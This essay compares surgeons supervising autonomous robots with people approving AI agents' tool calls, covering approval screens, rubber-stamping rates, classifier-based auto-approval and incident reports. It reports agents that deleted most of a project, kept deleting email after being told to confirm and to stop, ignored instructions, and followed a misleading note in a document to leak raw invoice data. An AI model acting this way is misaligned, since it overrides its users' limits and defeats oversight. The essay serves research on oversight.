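Bainbridge illustrates the loss of manual skill with operators adjusting an industrial process. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged changes and the process settles smoothly at the new level, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Surgeons also overshoot when they correct too hard from a delayed picture. Someone who takes over a surgical robot on a slow link after months without practice could overshoot for both reasons.

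The argument starts from the claim that some failures will always remain. Strauch's later commentary, also called *Ironies of Automation*, explains that removing the operator does not remove human error, because people still design and maintain the machine. The ROBODOC operations that damaged a hip muscle are arguably an example, since the planning system's designers had left the muscle out.

The conclusion holds only if nothing replaces the lost practice. A hospital could have its surgeons do some operations by hand or rehearse failures on a simulator. Bainbridge recommended both kinds of practice for industrial operators, and observed that the systems that need a person least often may need the most investment in training. A surgeon who had trained only with ROBODOC might not have been able to complete the 13 hip operations it failed to finish.

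Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A surgeon approving a radiation plan whose beams a computer has optimised is in much the same position.

The life-support experiment supports part of this account. When the students worked without the aid in the last part of the session, those who had used the less advanced versions stabilised the system better than they had at the beginning, while those whose aid had carried out the plan did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak. Approving plans for a few hours may have interfered with learning to control the system, but not noticeably with learning to diagnose its faults, which all the groups could still do.

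### Conditions that help supervisors

People who have less work to do can pay more attention to supervising. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on essentially the same life-support task, the most advanced aid acted by itself unless the operator stopped it. People using this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the repairs themselves, and did better working by hand after the aid failed. They apparently used the spare time to maintain their own understanding.

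The design of the veto may have helped, because every decision came with a fixed period for objections and people gained nothing by accepting a diagnosis quickly. The later aid acted as soon as the student confirmed, so quick approval meant finishing sooner. Manzey and colleagues warn that this difference in time pressure, along with the effects of practice, makes the earlier result hard to interpret. The result still suggests testing a short compulsory pause between showing a surgeon a plan and accepting an approval.

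People do not always use spare attention for supervision. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work becomes too easy, leaving less available when something suddenly happens. This would explain why a nearly idle supervisor can perform poorly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier results on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often and others finding no such increase.

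Keeping the person involved at important moments may be better than just reducing their workload. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots with partial automation, who still decided when to release the weapon, responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots with full automation. The surgeon who pressed a key for each phase of the robotic appendix operations in rabbits and the STAR operator who approved the firing of the needle in live pigs had similar roles.

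Good displays should also help, because supervisors need to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it had too few studies to rule out an effect. Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, cite experiments in which task-related visual overlays reduced collisions and helped more people finish. They also warn that extra cameras and sensors can overload an operator if the system simply adds their output to the screen.

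The machine's reliability affects how closely people watch it. In a 1993 experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss in their review, people noticed far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Nobody should make a surgical robot less reliable to keep its supervisor alert, but a simulator can provide the variation, and an approval screen can show the surgeon when a case differs from those the robot has handled well.

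### Judging a plan and taking over

Approving a plan and taking over from the machine require different kinds of awareness. To approve a cut in bone, a surgeon needs to know that the scan belongs to the patient, where the cut will go, and what the plan leaves out. Most of this information is available beforehand, so the surgeon can spend ten minutes on it, ask a colleague, or come back later.

A surgeon who takes over halfway through the cut also has to know where the tool is, how much bone it has removed, why it is behaving oddly and how to detach it safely. This information doesn't exist yet when the surgeon approves the plan, and it changes while the robot works. A surgeon who is poorly aware of it takes longer to notice a problem and react, and that delay already accounted for the largest part of the stopping distance on all but the slowest link.

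A person can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. The students whose aid carried out the plans they approved could still diagnose faults at the end, but they had fallen behind in controlling the system. An experienced surgeon who failed to notice during approval that the scan was the wrong one might still stop a bleeding vessel skillfully. A hospital that tests only one ability therefore learns little about the other.

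If a remote specialist approves the plan and a bedside surgeon might have to take over, the bedside surgeon needs to know beforehand the reasons for the plan and the signs that it is failing, because there may be no time to ask once the robot has gone wrong.

### Evidence from surgery

Even a surgeon at a console in the operating room has less information about the patient than one standing at the table. The da Vinci console shows an excellent magnified picture of the operating site, but the surgeon looks into a viewer and sees little of the patient's body, the robot's arms or the other staff. A surgeon who controls the instruments directly at least knows what they are doing, because they follow the surgeon's hands. Someone supervising an autonomous task from the same console would lose that source of information and still have the same narrow view.

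The surgical studies are few and small, so it is unclear how much this matters during a takeover. Varga and Haidegger asked five people with different amounts of experience to guide a loop along a wire using a research version of the da Vinci. The delay was below 20 ms, yet performance varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped the experienced participants but gave the novices more to think about. Varga and Haidegger describe these as qualitative observations and did not measure workload. The study shows that a short delay does not make up for inexperience, but the participants steered the robot themselves, so it did not test how someone performs after watching.

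Li, Wickens and colleagues studied a somewhat closer case, a simulated robot arm. They tested how people controlled it with different stages of the work automated, both in routine conditions and when something went wrong. In the 2014 meta-analysis, this study had the strongest possible correlations. As automation increased, routine performance consistently improved, workload fell and awareness got worse. A supervisor may therefore know less about an arm that seems easy to supervise.

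The animal and patient studies described earlier include only a few real takeovers, and none of them measured how long a surgeon watching a moving robot needed to understand an unexpected fault.

A simulator experiment could measure how quickly surgeons respond to a robot's mistakes, without risk to patients. Surgeons would approve a plan and watch a robot carry it out for 5 or 45 minutes before it made a mistake. Some would sit at a remote console and others beside a model patient, and a comparison group would do the same operation by hand. The researchers would record when each surgeon noticed the problem, when they correctly explained it and when they made the patient safe. Some sessions should contain no mistake, because repeatedly stopping a robot that is working correctly also puts the patient at risk.

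How safe it is to supervise automated surgery probably depends on the setting. Heemeyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Telesurgery and the importance of context* that different uses of telesurgery have very different requirements, and that it is especially suitable for urgent procedures where people with the right skills are scarce. In those cases, the local team is also least likely to be able to finish the procedure, and the remote specialist has the least time to study a plan. Experiments with experienced surgeons in well-staffed hospitals could therefore make supervision look safer than it would be where patients need it most.

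## How people approve the actions of AI agents

People who work with AI agents may answer dozens of approval requests a day, so software offers far more evidence about approval than surgery does. Most of that evidence is discouraging. Users approve nearly every request, and in the largest test they refused only about one dangerous command in seven. They do better when the screen shows an action's consequences. Many users now leave routine approvals to a second AI model, which seems to catch a much larger share of dangerous commands, although the best figures come from a company testing its own product.

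### How a gate works

The model inside an agent can change a file or send an email only by writing a request, known as a tool call, for a surrounding program called the harness to carry out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in coding agents. If a tool call would delete a folder, for example, the harness checks it against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or shows it to the user, who can allow or refuse it. Some products also let the user edit the request. The harness returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session.

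Approval requests differ mainly in how much each one covers. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code for its user. The user can edit and approve the agent's whole plan before work starts, and the agent must also ask before an irreversible action, such as a payment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked about much smaller steps. By default, it asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

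Other agents run from start to finish without pausing for approval, and the user checks only the final result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes this as the dominant arrangement. Checking at the end may be fine for a draft report, but it is too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to use automatic review that gave users little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that came under a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

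### Approving a whole plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the closest software equivalent of a surgeon approving a robot's plan. In the experiment, 248 people recruited online supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. It used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and acted only in a simulation.

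He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the initial plans were sound and three had flaws.

The participants could hardly tell the sound plans from the flawed ones. The clearest evidence comes from the 127 people who could not edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. Averaged over the tasks, the share who trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome was 87% for sound plans and 87% for flawed ones. Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work. For example, the agent followed a flawed plan for paying a credit card bill and, without help, paid it correctly 78% of the time. But about 84% of these participants trusted the currency plan, which never worked for them.

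The currency plan failed because it put the two transactions the user wanted into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained that rule beforehand. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look more trustworthy than they were.

| Share of tasks carried out correctly | No involvement | Checking actions | Editing the plan | Both |
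|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but damaged some plans that had been fine, most clearly for the alarm. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have prevented this by reading the plan. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

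Across all the groups, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases in which it had a top-rated plan. A newer model would probably make far fewer such mistakes. The finding about trust may still apply to newer models, because they also write more convincing plans. However, participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and might have read more carefully if their own money had been at risk.

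### What the approval screen shows

A request for a single action can look harmless when the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A note in one of the documents misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

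Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
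| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The last screen included an explicit statement that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, with links to the events behind it. It did not show whether the action broke the user's rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further benefit of arranging that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

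Arranging the facts also did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. One sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain a chain like this.

The drawbacks of better screens matter more in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments or deletions, but probably not for every small change to a file.

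*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 people in each. In the first, technology workers supervised three tasks at once. They and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of recipes wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added only two items, but its log listed three and the user believed it.

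Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the results are a reason not to judge an approval screen by how quick or confident its users are.

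### Setting the rules in advance

Asking people to approve fewer actions might save their attention for the important ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this in a study of 113 Americans who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals.

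One group had to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
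| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions (67%) that those rules sent back to them. People who were asked to approve each action allowed only 40% of the unrequested ones.

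Part of that gap arises because the strictest people had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But the overall blocking rate, which includes those automatic refusals, was still much lower with rules. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk when they set the rules, though Yan did not test this.

The second group's results are more troubling for anyone who hopes to ask only about risky actions, because picking out the right actions gives little protection if people approve them anyway. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved them 46% of the time.

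Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach, even if it was harmless. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real users would welcome. Yan also added people to the rules group after the first round of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### How often people approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan instead, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic thinks many people approve individual actions by reflex.

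A high approval rate does not by itself show that people aren't paying attention. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a perfect reviewer might also approve 97% of them. Users may reject plans more often than commands because a plan contains more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, rather than because they read plans more carefully. To test whether people are paying attention, researchers would need to include requests that people ought to refuse.

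In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

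The testers might have been more careful with their own files. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, 13.6% is far below the 45% of unsafe requests that people refused with the simplest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differed, and so did the share of requests that were unsafe. Half were unsafe in that experiment, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

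*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). Code review can miss a harmful action, such as sending a password to another computer, because the action may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of the agent's actions.

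Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. In the life-support experiment described earlier, students became more careful after the computer aid had misled them personally, but hearing about someone else's bad experience may not have the same effect.

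Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. People considered how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They checked less closely when they were short of time or trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

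### Rubber-stamping or monitoring

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

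Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In its view, effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, not on approving every action. This interpretation is plausible, and watching and stepping in is closer to Sheridan's idea of a supervisor than clicking through a long series of prompts is.

The interruption rate could also have risen without people paying more attention. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent at a prompt, but without prompts they have to interrupt it to make the same correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start, since those who disliked the agent would have stopped using it.

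Most interruptions seem meant to get the work right rather than to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers in Wu and colleagues' study gave similar answers. 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

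Watching an agent also works only if the person is there and the harm is slow enough to stop. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long. A command can delete a folder in well under a second. Someone monitoring an agent may therefore be good at noticing that it has misunderstood the task but much worse at preventing a sudden, permanent loss.

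### Letting software approve

Many users had reduced permission checks before companies offered a replacement. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, as safe but hard work to maintain.

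Anthropic's replacement is called auto mode. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks each tool call before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

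The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which is also needed to judge its performance. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if people read a few important requests more carefully than many trivial ones.

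Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model judged the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because the agents it sells are more useful when they can run for a long time without stopping.

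Comparable data from other companies are limited. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They do not report how many dangerous actions it misses, so the interruption rate could be low because the classifier is accurate or because it lets dangerous actions through. The classifier can open files before it decides, which is useful because a command that looks harmless can run a harmful script.

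Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the companies. Their monitoring software tracks which files an agent used to make other files, and checks the result against the user's restriction. In tests with a small open model, the software reduced the runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent also finished 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The software worked well partly because it could observe everything the agent did. When the researchers hid some of that information, it detected many fewer violations.

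### When agents cause damage

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as erasing a drive or overwriting source code. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. These reports show how the approval gates operated when something failed, but not how often agents go wrong, because people seldom write about uneventful sessions.

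Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action.

One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Delete protection was a suitable safeguard, but the user had to switch it off completely to get a legitimate job done. Letting the agent delete only the duplicates would probably have prevented most of the loss.

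Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on an email inbox. The agent began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when told to. The instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A harness that blocked the delete function until the researcher clicked a button would have held back the first deletion. Whether it would have saved the other messages depends on how many deletions each approval request covered, because a request to delete one named message is much easier to judge than a list of several hundred.

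Written instructions fail in this way fairly often. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction. In 28 reports, some of them among those 38, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session. A model that follows instructions more reliably might fix the first problem but not the second.

An approval prompt can work as designed and still not show users what they are approving. Approving the command "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever setup.py contains, which the prompt does not show. A careful user could open the file each time, but would soon be doing much of the agent's work.

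Zhong and colleagues propose letting an agent make changes before the user approves them, provided the user can undo them. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews which files changed, which is much easier than predicting what a command will do. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes because they remained separate. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with the usual setup and needed less input from the user.

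People need to review some actions before they happen. Restoring files does not help once an agent has leaked a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. This seems a better use of people's attention than prompting them about every command. But the user must still read the final list of changes, and after a long session that list could become another long document that people approve without reading.

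### Robots and laboratory equipment

General AI models can also operate physical equipment through tool calls. The harness can therefore hold a command to move a robot arm or open a valve until a person approves it, just as it can hold a command to delete a file. Very little published evidence shows how often people use these approval steps or how well they work.

Anthropic studied agent autonomy using a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. One group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Claude, the company's model, rated the average risk of these calls at 4.8 out of 10 and the agents' independence at 2.9, which suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic could not tell whether calls like these moved real containers or were part of a simulation, and gave no approval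 rate for them.

In the sample, 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so these averages are weak evidence about laboratories. Claude classified the calls and usually could not see what people did outside the conversation.

The voice-controlled robot arm experiment described earlier tested whether a person could interrupt a collision, not whether people would refuse a bad command before the arms moved.

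Physical work also limits the use of reversible changes. Sodium that has reacted with water can't be restored from an old copy, as a document can. Rehearsing the movement in a simulation could help if the simulation has the right containers in the right places. The gate would also have to cover fairly large actions, such as moving a container to another bench, because nobody could approve every small movement of the arm. The person would approve the destination and leave the route to the robot.

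A laboratory could test its gate much as Anthropic tested its prompts, by occasionally showing the operator a request for the wrong container. For safety, the equipment would ignore the planted request even if the operator approved it. The laboratory should repeat the test after several weeks of trouble-free work, when operators have had time to get used to saying yes.

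## Where the surgical model transfers to AI agents and where it fails

Experience with surgical robots applies best to software tasks that, like cutting bone, have an exact plan, a result that someone can check against the plan, and little change between approval and execution. Many of the jobs people give AI agents don't meet these conditions. But people can often rehearse a software change on a copy and undo it afterwards, an advantage that surgery lacks.

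In one example, a surgeon approves the cuts for a knee replacement and a robot makes them. In a second, hypothetical example, an online shop keeps 200,000 customer accounts in one database table. An AI agent proposes a migration, a change in how the live database stores its records. The agent would copy the accounts to a new table, merge duplicates, switch the website to the new table and delete the old one. The shop's manager approves the plan.

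### What the approver can know and judge

The knee plan gives the position and angle of every cut, so the surgeon can see what shape the bone will have afterwards. An AI agent's plan to "merge duplicate accounts" is much less exact. Two accounts might count as duplicates if they share an email address, or a name and postal address. The second rule would merge the accounts of a father and son who have the same name and live together. The manager may approve the plan with the first rule in mind while the agent applies the second.

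The manager could instead ask to see the script of commands that the agent will send to the database. A script specifies commands as exactly as a cutting path specifies a cutter's movements, but it doesn't specify what the commands will change. A cutter's path more or less determines which bone it removes, whereas the effect of a merge command depends on the contents of 200,000 records that nobody has read in full.

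The request would help more if it described the effect. For example, it could include the number of account pairs the rule would merge, say 1,500, and show 50 of them chosen at random. If 5% of the merges were wrong, the sample would have a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong pair. If only 0.5% were wrong, the chance would be 22%, so a sample of this size can reveal a bad rule but would probably miss rare exceptions.

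Either plan can also omit something important. The knee plan may describe the bone but not the ligaments around it, just as ROBODOC's hip plan left out the muscle. The migration plan may not mention a billing program that still reads the old table and will stop working when the agent deletes that table. To find the omission, someone has to ask what else is near the bone or what else uses the table.

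The two approvers also differ in expertise. The surgeon usually knows how to do the operation by hand and approves one plan for one patient. The manager may be using an agent because nobody at the shop can write database commands. In that case, the manager can judge whether the shop needs the migration but not whether the script is sound. The shop could pay a database engineer to review the script, much as radiotherapy departments have a physicist review each plan. People who work with agents may also get dozens of requests a day and approve nearly all of them, so even an expert has little attention for each one.

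The surgeon therefore meets the conditions on information and judgement for the bone, but the manager meets them only if the request shows the effect on the records and someone qualified reads it.

### Time to refuse

In telesurgery the delay comes from the communication link, but with a software agent it usually comes from the person. If an agent needs four minutes to carry out a 20-step migration, and a manager spends a minute on each step before approving it, the job takes 24 minutes, 20 of them spent on approval. A surgeon who spends ten minutes checking a plan adds proportionally much less time to a 90-minute operation.

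This matters for the condition on authority because, although the manager is free to refuse any step, every minute spent deciding visibly delays the work. That creates pressure to approve quickly or to switch off the approval gate. Approving the whole plan at once relieves the pressure, but that one approval has to cover all 20 steps.

The surgeon is under pressure to approve the plan too if it arrives when the patient is already anaesthetised, because refusing it would prolong or end the operation. Reviewing the plan a day earlier removes most of that pressure. The manager could also review the migration plan a day earlier, since few migrations have to happen within the hour.

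### Whether the machine does what the person approved

A surgical team can compare the robot's movements with the plan only as accurately as the registration allows. Database checks can be more thorough because software can compare every copied record with its original. Counting the accounts after the merge would not reveal whether the agent had merged the wrong 1,500 pairs, because 198,500 accounts would remain either way. Similarly, two landmark pins can fit a scan almost perfectly while the plan is at the wrong angle. A more informative check would use facts that the merging rule ignored, such as whether the two accounts had ever paid with the same card.

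Some jobs have no such check. If the manager asks the agent to improve the shop's relations with its suppliers, the manager has no agreed result to compare with what the agent did. Approving a plan for that job leaves most of the decisions to the agent.

The surgical team also fixes the leg in place so that the knee stays still, whereas the shop's database keeps changing as orders arrive. If the shop takes 30 orders a minute and the manager needs two hours to approve the plan, 3,600 orders will arrive in the meantime and the plan may be out of date.

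The shop could close while the agent works, the equivalent of clamping the leg. Or it could give each record a version number that rises whenever the record changes. Before changing a record, the database compares the record's current number with the one the agent saw when it made the plan, and rejects the change if they differ. This catches any alteration to the record, however small, whereas STAR's check on its bowel markers ignores small movements. But both checks miss changes in things they don't measure; a version number would not reveal that another program had started using the old table the day before.

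The requirement that the machine carry out the plan faithfully is therefore easier to meet for the copying than for the knee cut, but harder to meet for the merging unless the manager has approved an exact rule.

### Illustration: small departures in a long plan

Longer plans have more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of departing from what the approver understood. In a plan of n steps, the chance of at least one departure is

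1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table also shows the result for an agent that is ten times as reliable.

| Length of plan | 1% chance per step | 0.1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 18% | 2% |
| 200 steps | 87% | 18% |

If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from the approved plan at each step, it will depart about twice, on average, in a 200-step plan. At the same rate, a knee replacement, which needs only about six main cuts, would have a 6% chance of any departure. An agent with one-tenth the departure rate can take about ten times as many steps for the same overall risk, so people may end up no safer if they respond to better agents by approving longer plans.

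The 1% departure rate is an assumption, and real steps are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood the word "duplicate" will probably get every step that depends on it wrong. For the same average rate, this clustering means that fewer plans contain departures, but those plans contain more of them. Many departures are harmless, such as a different name for a temporary file. Checking after every 20 steps would give someone the chance to find each departure before the agent built up to 180 more steps on it, though it would not prevent the departures themselves.

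### Stopping, undoing and rehearsing

The stopping distance of a surgical tool has a counterpart in software. A script that changes 5,000 accounts a second would alter 50,000, a quarter of the total, if the manager took ten seconds to notice a problem and stop the script. A faster connection would not help. The agent could instead work in batches of 1,000 accounts, with an automatic check after each batch. Any error that the check can detect would then affect at most 1,000 accounts, however slowly the manager reacts.

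Software's main advantage over surgery is that its work can often be undone. A surgeon cannot put milled bone back, but many databases let a program group its changes into a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. If a check fails before the transaction is complete, the database discards all the changes and customers notice nothing. Once the transaction is complete, the business can still restore a backup.

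However, restoring a backup would erase every order placed since the shop made it, unless the shop had stored those orders elsewhere. It also would not recall an email that the website had sent to the father about the son's purchases. An agent that controls laboratory or factory equipment is closer to the surgical robot, because restoring a backup would not undo what the equipment had physically done.

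Software also allows a better rehearsal than surgery does. The agent can run the whole migration on a recent copy of the database, and the manager can review the result before approving the real run. A surgical robot can trace its path above the bone, but the team cannot practise the cut on a copy of the patient's ligaments. Rehearsing the migration would reveal the forgotten billing program only if the test environment included it, and whoever sets up that environment could forget it too.

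Both cases need a fallback. In surgery this is a surgeon at the bedside who can take over, and in the shop it might be an engineer who knows the database, with the old table still intact. When choosing the first bone procedure to automate, Yang and colleagues suggest considering how much harm the patient would suffer if the team had to switch to a non-autonomous procedure. They advise against starting with an operation that requires opening a major blood vessel with no way to close it again. A migration that deletes the old table early has the same fault, because an engineer who takes over halfway through cannot go back to that table.

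The manager can meet the condition on timely intervention more fully than the surgeon can if the database change is rehearsed, made in small batches and leaves the old table intact. Without these safeguards, the manager is probably worse off than the surgeon, because a database can change far faster than a cutter moves.

### A narrow machine and a general one

A bone-surgery robot does one job, so tests on a hundred knees help predict how well it will do on the next one. An AI agent may migrate a database and then book a hotel, and its record on migrations is little help in predicting how well it will book hotels.

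Yang and colleagues recommend automating narrow steps first. In an emergency operation to remove a clot from the brain, for example, they would first automate steering the catheter through the blood vessels, the hardest part. Local staff can insert the catheter with modest training, so there is little need to automate that step. The shop could similarly have the agent write the script and do the copying, while a member of staff decides which doubtful pairs of accounts belong to the same person.

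Another difficulty is that a system can change after it has been tested. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) points out that existing law deals with the risks present when a device enters the market, although a device that learns may behave differently later. An agent can change overnight if its maker replaces the model behind it, and the shop's experience from last month would then be with a different system.

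Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch also call for standard levels of autonomy for healthcare robots, to make it clearer who is responsible for what. It would be hard to give an AI agent a single level, because one user may approve every command while another lets the same agent run all night.

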